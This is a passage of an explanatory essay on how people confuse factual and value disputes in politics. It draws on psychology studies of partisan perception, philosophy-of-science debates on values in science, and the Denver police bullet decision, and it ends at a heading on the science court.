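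A fact does not become a matter of opinion because someone's principles make it irrelevant to their position. An opponent of the death penalty can consistently say that executions would be wrong even if they deterred murder, and leave the question of deterrence to criminologists. They start to confuse fact and value when they also insist that executions do not deter murder, or say that deterrence is just a point of view. Few people keep the two separate in practice, as the debate in Nebraska showed.

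It is harder to tell whether a particular appeal to principle is sincere. One could ask people, before they see any evidence, whether it would matter to them. But Lilley and Wheaton found that people predict poorly how a fact will affect them, so an honest answer may still be wrong. A stronger sign of insincerity is that someone mentions the principle only after the evidence has gone against them.

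### Agreeing to disagree

Calling a factual question a matter of opinion may at least reduce hostility. Setionago (2026), in *People are far more disturbed by someone who is "wrong"*, reports an experiment by Andras Molnar and George Loewenstein in which people reacted more calmly to the same disagreement when a reminder described the other person's belief as "different" instead of "incorrect". Anna and Ben will probably part on better terms if they decide that the minimum wage is a matter of opinion than if each accuses the other of not caring about poor people.

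But the calm may come from avoiding the subject. Oktar and Lombrozo found that the paths together predicted how willing people were to befriend those who disagreed with them, but that seeing the issue as subjective made no difference. Seeing it as subjective did make people far less willing to talk to those who disagreed. People were most open to conversation about questions they thought were important and had a right answer, even when they considered their opponents ill informed.

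## What people conclude about those who disagree

When two people disagree about a policy, each has to explain why the other won't change their mind. They may call the question a matter of opinion, which usually avoids hostility, or decide that the other person is ignorant, unreasonable or uncaring. Their choice depends partly on whether they think the dispute is about facts or values.

### Naive realism

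The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for people's conviction that they see the world as it really is. Someone with this conviction expects other reasonable people to reach the same conclusions from the same information, and so assumes that anyone who doesn't is uninformed, irrational or biased.

People who reason like this can easily miss that an opponent may hold different factual beliefs, as Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) argue in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*. In the minimum-wage example, Anna expects 5,000 lost jobs and Ben expects 20,000, and both count one lost job as heavily as eight pay rises. If Anna assumes her figure is so obvious that Ben accepts it too, she can explain his opposition only by supposing that he counts a lost job as heavily as more than 20 pay rises, and she concludes that he hardly cares about low-paid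 workers. If Ben likewise assumes that Anna accepts his figure, he can explain her support only by supposing that she counts a lost job as less than five pay rises, and he concludes that she hardly cares about the unemployed. Some political scientists think American voters often make this mistake about each other.

Clara and Dan can make the opposite mistake. Both expect 10,000 lost jobs, but Clara gives each one a weight of 8 and Dan a weight of 15. If Clara assumes that any decent person would use her weight, she will infer from Dan's opposition that he expects more than 12,500 lost jobs and has the facts wrong. If Dan makes the same assumption about his weight, he will infer that Clara expects fewer than 6,700.

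According to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross, he and Ward thought that people enter political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will quickly narrow the disagreement, but soon lose that confidence. By Ross's account in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, people who have explained how things are and still meet disagreement decide that the other side is biased.

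When people argue a value dispute as a factual one, they seem likely to conclude that their opponents are ignoring evidence. Suppose Clara shows Dan a good study that estimates job losses at 9,000, and he accepts it. His score moves from −50 to −35, so he still opposes the rise. Unless Clara notices that he weighs lost jobs differently than she does, she will probably think he is ignoring the study, even though he has accepted it.

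In one of Ross's studies, students read questionnaires that other students had filled in. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* reports that the students attributed the views of peers who agreed with them to reason, and the views of peers who disagreed to sources of error.

Robinson and colleagues found that partisans also exaggerate how far apart they are. In 1989 they recruited 27 supporters and 25 opponents of abortion rights from campus groups at Stanford. The students rated their sympathy for the women in six stories about abortion, some involving rape or a genetic disease and others a casual affair or a career. They then guessed the ratings that typical members of each side would give. The real gap between the groups was 2.0 points. Supporters of abortion rights guessed 3.3 and opponents guessed 3.7, and the opponents were more sympathetic than either side had expected. These were small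 groups of activists, but in a second study, about a racially charged incident in New York, students who took neither side also exaggerated the gap between the two sides.

### Stupid or evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that "conservatives think liberals are stupid, and liberals think conservatives are evil". Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated each side on six descriptions of unintelligence, such as "irrational" and "don't appreciate facts", and six of immorality, such as "have bad intentions" and "don't care about others". The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

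| Study | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liberals and conservatives in general | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 2. Voters in a North Carolina referendum | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 3. Democrats and Republicans | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 4. Democrats and Republicans, smaller sample | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

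Both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral in every study, so Krauthammer was wrong that liberals see conservatives as evil rather than stupid. The immorality ratings were also near or below the middle of the scale, lower than they would likely be if people thought their opponents were evil.

Study 2 is the most relevant to policy disputes. In November 2018, North Carolinians voted on six amendments to the state constitution, including protection for hunting, a lower ceiling on income tax and a requirement that voters show photo identification. Three weeks later, residents learned that conservatives had generally approved the amendments and liberals had generally rejected them, and rated explanations for each side's votes. People can disagree about hunting or taxes without either side getting a fact wrong. Yet participants were more willing to say that their opponents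 had not thought clearly than that they had bad motives. Some may have had real factual disputes in mind, such as how common voter fraud is, but the ratings fit the idea that people often mistake a difference in values for an error.

The wording probably explains part of the difference. "Not thinking clearly" is milder than "immoral", and participants rated even their own side slightly higher for unintelligence than for immorality. But the gap was two to four times as large for opponents. Polls have also given conflicting answers. When the Pew Research Center asked partisans to compare the other party with the average American, 55 per cent of Republicans and 47 per cent of Democrats called their opponents more immoral, while 36 and 38 per cent called them more unintelligent. When Axios offered a list of adjectives, both parties chose "ignorant" more often than "evil". Both polls could be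 right if many partisans think their opponents are foolish but don't think much of the average American's intelligence either.

In the fourth study, participants also guessed how the two parties rated each other, and thought the ratings were harsher than they were.

### Suspicions about basic morality

Some people doubt their opponents' morals even on matters unrelated to policy. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, asked Americans about acts that almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, animal abuse and child pornography. In a sample of 700 that resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity, participants guessed, on average, that 23 per cent of the other party found such acts acceptable. Republicans thought 15 per cent of Democrats accepted child pornography, and Democrats thought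 more than a quarter of Republicans accepted wrongful imprisonment.

People generally overestimate the size of small groups, and participants also guessed that 13 per cent of their own party accepted these acts, so the clearly partisan part of the error is about 10 points. Participants don't seem to have simply exaggerated to express partisan feeling. Half of them could earn 50 cents for accurate estimates, and their figures for opponents were only about 3 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Those who suspected their opponents most were also the least willing to talk to them.

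Puryear and colleagues then tested a simple correction. In their largest experiment, 810 people read the profile of a partner with whom they expected to solve puzzles. Some were given a political ally and others an opponent, and some of those with an opponent also learned that the partner condemned six of the wrongs. People who were not told this saw the opponent as less human than people with an ally saw theirs, for instance as less rational or less able to control themselves. The difference disappeared among those who were told, and the share who asked for a new partner fell from 17 to 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among people with an ally. They also expected the opponent to solve more puzzles, although condemning murder is unrelated to skill at puzzles. Doubts about an opponent's character apparently make the opponent look less able as well.

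Another experiment compared the correction with news that the opponent enjoyed the same activities, such as listening to music. That helped too, but less. Learning that a single opponent condemned all six wrongs improved opinions of the whole party, and lowered participants' estimate of the share of the party who accepted such acts from 15 to 9 per cent. In a pilot study, however, 80 per cent of people said that such information would not change their opinion of someone. Nobody knows how long the improvement lasts, and the effects of some similar corrections have faded.

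Puryear and colleagues didn't study policy arguments, but their results suggest why Anna might so readily believe that Ben is callous. Someone who already thinks that many opponents tolerate obvious wrongs has little reason to ask whether one of them opposes higher pay because of a factual disagreement.

### Wrong or merely different

An opponent who has a fact wrong can also provoke strong feelings. Molnar and Loewenstein's experiment with the words "different" and "incorrect" was one of four preregistered studies, with 2,027 American adults in all, in *The misery of misbelief* (2026). *FALSE and FURIOUS* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2020) gives the text of one of their scenarios. A neighbour called Jill takes down her banners supporting the mayor because a newspaper article has convinced her that the mayor is corrupt. The participant knows from a very reliable source that the newspaper made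 the story up. Some participants then read that they and Jill had "different beliefs" about the mayor, while others read that Jill had "incorrect beliefs".

The word "incorrect" disturbed people more. Both groups already knew that Jill was mistaken, so the word gave them no new information and can only have changed what they focused on.

In another study, participants gave their views on subjects such as climate change and capital punishment, then read an invented social media post that took the opposite view. The surer they were that its author was wrong, the more the post disturbed them and the more likely they were to say they would avoid, distrust or block that person. Being sure that the author's belief was merely different did not predict avoidance. However, people found it harder to imagine having a relative or romantic partner whose beliefs differed from theirs, even if they didn't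 think those beliefs were false.

This study is weaker evidence than the story about Jill, because people who are surest that someone is wrong may also care most about the topic. In the studies where people recalled disagreements from their own lives, the topics differed along with the labels. One participant recalled a disagreement about whether couples should live together before marriage, and another recalled a friend who thought soda and fast food were harmless.

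Molnar and Loewenstein (2026), in *The difference between 'agree to disagree' and 'you're wrong'*, suggest three reasons why false beliefs are upsetting. Such beliefs can lead to harmful decisions, threaten the sense that people share one reality, and make the person who holds them seem biased or irrational. The third is naive realism again. Molnar and Loewenstein also draw a conclusion close to the claim that scientisation polarises people. If people defend their values with facts, they may turn a disagreement about priorities into one about who is right, which is harder to tolerate. None of the four studies tested this directly, since the dispute with Jill was factual whichever word participants read.

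People seem to gain little respect from opponents by citing facts. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* reports that, across many studies, people thought opponents more rational when they argued from personal experience rather than facts. The paper suggests this is because anyone can answer one fact with another, while it is harder to doubt someone's account of their own suffering.

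### Disagreement about moral values

Jung and Clifford (2025), in *Varieties of Values*, studied value disagreements with a conjoint experiment, in which participants rate invented people whose characteristics the researchers choose at random. They varied each person's gender, age, ethnicity, party, career, religion, education and hobby, and whether the person agreed with a statement about values. Because these were random, the people who disagreed with a participant had on average the same mix of ages, parties and jobs as those who agreed. Apart from chance variation, any difference between the two groups' average ratings must therefore come from the disagreement. The researchers can also use the same ratings to measure the effect of party and compare the two effects on one scale.

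The 863 participants came from a panel representative of the American population. Each first responded to six statements, such as "It is important to me to never act unfairly", and said how closely each response was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. The statements covered 21 values in all. Participants then read about six people, each of whom agreed or disagreed with one of the statements. They said how positively they felt about each person, how happy they would be to have that person as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would be letting that person look after their house.

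On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement about a value lowered the average of the three ratings by 0.11. Belonging to the other party instead of the participant's own lowered it by 0.09. The cost of disagreement was larger when participants saw the value as a moral matter:

| Rating | Fall when the value is least moral to the participant | Fall when it is most moral |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling towards the person | 0.09 | 0.16 |
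| Having them as a neighbour | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Letting them look after the house | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Disagreement about care for others, fairness, benevolence and concern for all people did the most damage to people's opinions of those who disagreed with them. Disagreement about pleasure, personal success and excitement was among the least damaging. People can apparently dislike someone a little for not sharing their love of excitement and still trust them. Jung and Clifford explain this pattern in terms of cooperation, since someone who rejects fairness may cheat you, while someone who doesn't care about success is no threat.

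The researchers randomly assigned the disagreement, but participants decided for themselves how moral each value was. The values they considered moral could therefore differ from the others in some further way, though accounting for how strongly participants felt about them did not change the result. A bigger limitation is that hardly anyone in politics rejects fairness outright. Clara and Dan both care about low-paid workers and about the unemployed, and differ only in how much. A typical policy dispute should therefore reduce goodwill less than this experiment suggests, provided that opponents understand each other. Puryear and colleagues' results suggest that many don't, and someone who thinks the other party lacks basic morals may react to its members much as participants reacted to the invented people.

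Moral disagreement can also make people less open to arguments about something else. In one experiment in *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), people read a message in favour of a tax reform, and some read a version that also supported a ban on adoption by transgender people. Among 604 opponents of the ban, support for the tax reform was 8 percentage points lower for those who read that version. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 points. Still, a moral disagreement about abortion similarly weakened arguments about trade. The paper found little sign that economic disagreements affected people's moral views.

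### Looking wrong and looking bad

Molnar and Loewenstein think that differences in belief cause little trouble in themselves, while Jung and Clifford found that a difference in values matters more than a difference in party. Both can be true if people think that moral questions have right answers. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* describes how the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested whether people think this. They told participants that somebody else had rejected a moral statement they agreed with, for example that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants then chose between answers such as "The other person is surely mistaken" and that neither of them was. Those who choose the first answer treat a moral disagreement much like a factual one. *The dual nature of partisan prejudice* argues that such people have reason to see their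 political opponents as they see flat-earthers, whereas people who think of moral disagreement as a difference in taste have little reason for prejudice.

People's feelings about opponents may therefore depend less on whether a dispute is about facts or values than on whether they think someone must be mistaken. In a moral dispute, an opponent can look both wrong and bad. Treating a factual dispute as one about values can thus have opposite effects. Calling the minimum wage a matter of taste may calm Anna and Ben, but calling it a matter of basic decency will make each look heartless to the other.

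When Clara and Dan argue about job losses instead of their values, each is likely to think the other ignorant at first and biased later. No experiment has compared this with Anna and Ben's moralising of a factual dispute on a single issue, and existing studies measure hostility too differently to show which is worse. There is some reason to think that moralising a factual dispute does more harm, because a good estimate could have settled it, but people who think each other heartless are unlikely to trust each other's estimates.

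## Whether facts and values can be separated

Anna and Ben would have less reason to think each other heartless if they first asked how many jobs the minimum-wage rise will eliminate, and only then how much a lost job should count. This advice works only if people can tell the two questions apart, which many philosophers doubt. The philosopher of science Kevin Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, reports that most scholars of the subject have given up the ideal of keeping social and ethical values out of scientists' judgements of evidence. Their objections could show that the advice is impossible to follow, or only that it is harder than it sounds.

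### Words that describe and judge at once

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) uses "cruel" as his main example of a word that describes and evaluates at once. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions is describing what happened. A parent who calls a teacher very cruel is criticising him, and would puzzle people by adding that he is a good man. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept, unlike "wrong", which gives almost no description of an act.

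The English philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that words like "cruel" could be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Calling an act cruel might mean that it causes deep suffering and that it is wrong. Putnam replies that this description does not match the acts we call cruel. Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into debauchery to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam concludes that nobody can state the descriptive part without using "cruel" or a synonym, and that people could not learn the word without at some point sharing the ethical outlook behind it.

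The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, thinks that people can always separate description from judgement if they want to. In his example of rape, the description is roughly that a man forces a woman to have sex against her will, and the judgement is that this is a serious offence. He adds that researchers need such a description to find out which measures make rape less common. His definition works fairly well, but Putnam's examples suggest that "cruel" is harder to define in this way.

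People who disagree about a policy seldom need to agree on a definition, though. Two people who dispute whether solitary confinement is cruel can find out, without agreeing on what cruelty is, how many hours a day prisoners spend alone and how many become mentally ill. Thick concepts such as cruelty therefore make it hard to sort sentences into facts and opinions, but they do much less to stop people from splitting a dispute into a factual question and a question of value. Splitting it is harder when people have only the thick word to work with. In the film experiment by Kahan and colleagues, viewers had to say whether protesters had threatened people, and the answer depends partly on what behaviour one thinks a passer-by should have to put up with. They would probably have disagreed less about how close the protesters stood.

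Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Putnam accepts that it can be useful to distinguish facts from values, as it can be useful to distinguish chemistry from other subjects. He rejects what he calls a dichotomy, the view that every statement must be either factual or evaluative and that nobody can reason about the evaluative ones. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, quotes him complaining that people often mishear him as denying that there is any difference.

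Putnam's most serious charge against the dichotomy is that it works as a "discussion-stopper", because people who hear that something is a value judgement conclude that there is nothing more to say. The advice to separate facts from values would do harm if it had that effect. Clara, who counts a lost job as heavily as eight pay rises, and Dan, who counts it as heavily as 15, could still ask each other why. Dan might know what long unemployment does to a family, or Clara might point out that some people who lose their jobs will soon find others.

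Putnam also argues that science depends on values, because scientists prefer simple, coherent and plausible theories, and these preferences are judgements about what one ought to believe. Schurz accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. Clara and Dan can agree on what makes a good study of job losses while disagreeing about how much the losses matter. The advice is harder to defend if moral and political values affect what counts as a fact.

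### How strong the evidence has to be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

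A simple rule shows how the cost of error affects the verdict. Suppose an official must call a chemical either harmful or safe. A false alarm, which means calling a safe chemical harmful, leads to needless regulation. A miss, which means calling a harmful chemical safe, leaves people exposed to it. If a correct verdict costs nothing, the expected cost of saying "harmful" is the probability that the chemical is safe multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of saying "safe" is the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the cost of a miss. Saying "harmful" is therefore the better choice when:

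Probability of harm > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Karl and Lena both accept that the probability of harm is 30 per cent. Karl thinks a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, and Lena thinks the two are equally bad.

| Person | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of saying "harmful" | Expected cost of saying "safe" | Verdict |
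|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Harmful |
| Lena | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Not harmful |

The same rule gave the threshold for evacuating Love Canal.

Karl and Lena agree about the evidence, but anyone who heard only their verdicts would think one of them had the science wrong. If they argued about the verdicts, they would be treating a value dispute as a factual one without knowing it. They could avoid this by asking how likely harm is, and how bad it would be to wrongly call the chemical harmful or wrongly call it safe, instead of asking whether it is harmful. Rudner's argument therefore shows that a verdict that sounds purely factual may need separating into facts and values, which is a reason to follow the advice more thoroughly.

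Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, similarly argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines tests on a batch of polio vaccine that leave a small chance that it contains live virus. The batch might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe must fail either the vet treating the monkey or the doctor treating the child. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each of them can decide whether to use the vaccine.

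Rudner had already answered the idea that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. A scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the "great difficulties" with his view, which he said might be fatal. Another difficulty was that physics books state their laws without attaching probabilities to them.

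Schurz thinks the problem soon stops mattering in practice. If scientists are 95 per cent sure that a risk lies between 4 and 6 per cent, people can use the middle figure or check both ends of the range, and doubt about the 95 per cent won't change what they do. He is right when the whole range falls on one side of a person's threshold. If the probability of harm could be anything from 25 to 35 per cent, Karl will still say "harmful" and Lena will still say "not harmful". If it could be anything from 5 to 60 per cent, neither has a clear answer, and a scientist who reports only the middle of the range has decided for them how to treat the uncertainty.

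### Choices made before the verdict

Scientists also make choices long before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats they had dosed for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily. Experts classified the slides of the female rats' livers for that study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review voted when they disagreed, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their reassessment.

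A pathologist who counts doubtful growths as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver. The pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the doubtful growths were on them. Douglas argues that pathologists in this position have to consider the consequences of each mistake, since officials who see only the final tumour count cannot do it for them.

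Schurz replies that pathologists should mark doubtful slides and leave them out of the calculation. But leaving them out also biases the result. Suppose 50 rats received a high dose, and 10 had clear tumours and another 10 had doubtful growths. The tumour rate is 40 per cent if all the doubtful growths count as tumours and 20 per cent if none do. Leaving out the 10 rats with doubtful growths gives 10 in 40, or 25 per cent, which is much closer to the rate for treating the growths as harmless. Reporting the full range, 20 to 40 per cent, would better fit Schurz's own principle that scientists should disclose every source of error.

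More data would help as well. Schurz calculates that, for a study looking for a 15-point rise in cancer, using 2,000 rats in each group instead of 100 could reduce the chances of a false alarm and a miss to far below 0.01 per cent. However, Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. At that price, two groups of 2,000 would cost about $60 million.

Similar choices arise in other sciences. One climate model may be better at predicting gradual change and another at predicting sudden extreme events. In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political Forum*, Badano notes that the choice between them depends on how much priority people should give to preparing for the worst. Economists can judge how well a country is doing by its gross domestic product or by the United Nations' Human Development Index. Elliott accepts that they can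 say which measure they used, so that nobody mistakes the result for the last word on well-being, but they still have to choose one. He also doubts that scientists can hand every such decision to officials, since a single project contains so many. Hedging has limits too, because a statement that a chemical "might possibly" cause cancer is hard to fault but of little use to a regulator.

Winsberg goes further and argues that scientists cannot tell others which values affected their work. He imagines a pedestrian who asks an expert on trucks whether there is time to cross the road. The expert's "yes" combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how bad it would be to be hit, and the expert may not know how much each contributed. A list of the expert's values would not help much, because everyone wants both to get across and to avoid being hit. The pedestrian would need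 to know how much weight the expert gave to each.

This is a serious objection to asking scientists to declare their values, but the declaration is often unnecessary. Dube ran 32 versions of his analysis of California's fast-food wage and got both positive and negative effects on jobs, so readers can see how much the result depends on his choices, whatever values lay behind them. The method tests only the choices a researcher thinks to vary, and it suits a statistical analysis better than a large simulation, which has too many combinations to try them all. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) take a similar middle position. They concede that critics have refuted some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but hold that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Separating facts from values is therefore a matter of degree, and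 is easier for a count of jobs than for a forecast of the climate in 2100.

### Conditional recommendations

If scientists only reported probabilities, many people would not know what to do with them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that scientists who advise governments must make value judgements for practical reasons. Schurz disagrees. He thinks advisers can be useful without choosing anyone's basic values if their recommendations take the form "if you value X, do Y".

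A recommendation of the form "if you want X, do Y" is sound only if Y is the only way or the best way to achieve X. For example, knocking a hole in the wall lets fresh air into a room, but opening a window is a better way to do it. The adviser also has to list the side effects of Y, because people who want X may change their minds when they learn about them.

Schurz's main example is an earthquake warning. Leaving home does the same harm whether or not the earthquake comes, so the rule is simpler than the one for the chemical. People should leave if the probability of an earthquake exceeds the harm of leaving divided by the harm of being caught at home. If the probability is 5 per cent, an adviser could say, "If you think being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as leaving, leave." A mother might then take her children away while a farmer stayed to look after his animals, and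 both would have followed the advice.

Schurz contrasts this with the case of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for giving the all-clear beforehand. The experts said they had only described the recent tremors as within the normal range. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the experts and upheld only the conviction of the official, who had passed the all-clear to the media. Whoever was to blame, a simple all-clear left residents unable to weigh the risk for themselves.

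A conditional recommendation can also keep a value dispute from becoming a dispute about science. In December 2020 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, stated that a hard lockdown was "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. Schurz objects that, as Hume argued, no recommendation follows from facts alone, and that the statement did not weigh the lockdown's benefits against its harms. The statement made anyone who opposed the lockdown seem to oppose science. In November 2021 the academy instead offered two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or limits on contact only for the unvaccinated. People could then reject the strict lockdown without denying any facts.

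An adviser could give such advice on the 2023 minimum wage bill. Using CBO's average estimate of job losses, the adviser could say, "If you think one lost job matters less than about 12 pay rises, support it." Clara would then know to support the bill and Dan to oppose it, and neither would need to dispute the forecast. But Dan would support the bill if the adviser used CBO's median estimate, so giving him only the average would make part of his decision for him.

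Schurz defends his proposal partly by arguing that nobody can justify basic values as objectively as scientists justify facts. Putnam rejects that view, but Schurz's proposal does not depend on it. Someone who thinks there is a right answer about how much a lost job matters can still accept that labour economists should not decide it for everyone else.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on what they show

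An adviser who makes a recommendation conditional on a value ("if you value X, do Y") still has to choose which facts to report. The British philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* (Persuasion, 2026) that the deepest political divisions are over this kind of choice. He accepts that surveys have exaggerated how much people disagree about plain facts, but argues that people who agree on those facts can still disagree about which of them matter, what caused them and what they are examples of. He calls this interpretive polarisation.

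In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann observed that most public events happen far away and involve people and institutions that no citizen can know directly. Citizens therefore depend on simplified pictures of the world, which they get from journalists, politicians and others who also depend on such pictures. Lippmann called this picture the pseudo-environment and thought people mistook it for reality. It also guides what they notice, so that "we define first and then see".

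Williams illustrates this with the murder of Henry Nowak, a white British student aged 18. Vickrum Digwa, who is Sikh, stabbed him, and members of Digwa's family told the police that Nowak had carried out a racist attack on Digwa. Officers handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying and dismissed him when he said he had been stabbed and could not breathe. Their body cameras recorded it, so there was little dispute about what had happened. Many on the populist right took the case as proof that British institutions treat white people worse than minorities. Most liberals treated it as an isolated tragedy that the far right was exploiting. The two sides had reacted the opposite way in 2020, when the American police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, who was black. Liberals saw the killing as a symptom of racism throughout society, while conservatives stressed the details of the case and often doubted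 that racism explained it.

Confirming every detail of either death would not have settled these arguments. Williams thinks that a belief such as the one about unequal treatment in Britain is an interpretation too broad and too charged to check directly. He is right that agreeing on the facts does not show which of them matter. Stevenson made a similar point about the wage dispute, where the two sides' attitudes determined which facts were relevant.

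But parts of an interpretation are factual. The claim that the police would have believed a dying Sikh student is about how officers behave, and so is the claim that Chauvin would not have killed a white man. One death is poor evidence for either claim. Records of many police encounters would be better evidence, although researchers would have to choose which encounters to compare, and partisans might distrust the result. To be consistent, someone who thinks that Floyd's death revealed a pattern and Nowak's did not, or the reverse, should be able to point to evidence for one pattern that is missing for the other. How much attention each death deserved is partly a question of value, and people could argue about it openly without waiting for the records.

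## Decision procedures that separate facts from values

Some institutions have tried to separate facts from values in their decision procedures. They give the factual questions to experts and leave the values to officials or voters. One proposal would instead have people bet on the answers to the factual questions. The best-known success concerned police ammunition in Denver, Colorado.

### The Denver bullet dispute

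In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets. They said these bullets lacked stopping effectiveness, meaning that someone who had been shot might still fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters said it would flatten on impact, stop people more reliably and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. A draft law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library, 1974), would have banned the police from using such bullets. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

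In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman argued that the two sides were supporting or opposing particular bullets without saying what a police bullet ought to achieve. Dawes (1979) wrote in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that policymakers and ballistics experts had ended up doing each other's jobs badly.

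Hammond and Adelman began by asking the policymakers what mattered to them. Three things did: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these, and a formula combined the ratings:

Score = (weight × stopping effectiveness) + (weight × safety from serious injury) + (weight × safety of bystanders)

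The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested giving each consideration a third.

The ratings showed that both sides had wrongly assumed that a bullet that stopped people better had to injure them more. Stopping effectiveness depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while the danger of serious injury and the danger to bystanders both depended mainly on how deeply a bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore be effective at stopping people without being more dangerous. The formula selected one that had more stopping effectiveness than the old bullet, was less likely to cause serious injury and was less dangerous to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

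Because the new bullet beat the old one on all three counts, anybody who cared about any of them had a reason to prefer it, however they weighted them. The weights mattered only for choosing among the best bullets. According to Dawes, only eight bullets had no rival that was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one. Any set of weights would have led to one of those eight, so the experts' ratings ruled out the rest before anyone had settled a question of value.

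The invented ratings in this table show how the weights affect the rest of the choice. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The last three columns give the total score under equal weights, under weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent that favour stopping effectiveness, and under weights of 10, 60 and 30 per cent that favour avoiding injury.

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Safety from serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Equal weights | Weights favouring stopping | Weights favouring safety from injury |
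|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 42 | 48 |
| A | 90 | 30 | 35 | 52 | 79 | 38 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 69 | 63 |
| C | 25 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 36 | 73 |

A police officer who cared mostly about stopping effectiveness would choose A, and a civil-liberties campaigner who cared mostly about injuries would choose C. Each would rather keep the old bullet than accept the other's favourite. B is the only new bullet that both prefer to the old one. If Denver's bullet resembled B, the equal weights did not have to be correct to produce a result that everyone could accept.

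But equal weights are not neutral. Injury and danger to bystanders rose and fell together, so counting them separately gave two-thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single consideration. If the two were averaged into one rating for harm and given half the weight, B would still win in the table, but A would overtake C, by 61 to 51. The choice of scale also affects the scores. Dawes warns that adding up unlike quantities makes no sense until they are on a common scale, and the usual method of doing this depends on how much the available options differ. Adding one extremely weak bullet to the list could therefore change how much stopping effectiveness counts.

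Dawes argues that in many tasks the exact weights hardly matter. If two considerations are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice as heavily as the second has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that does the reverse. But he says this seems to hold only when the considerations do not conflict. They necessarily conflicted among the eight best bullets, since a bullet that was better than another on one consideration had to be worse on the other for both to stay on the list. Weights therefore matter most for the options that remain after the experts have narrowed the list.

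Values can also enter through the ratings, because an expert has to decide what counts as a "serious" injury. But Denver's procedure avoided much of the difficulty Winsberg sees in passing values between scientists and others, because the officials' weights went straight into the formula and the experts did not need to know them.

### The science court

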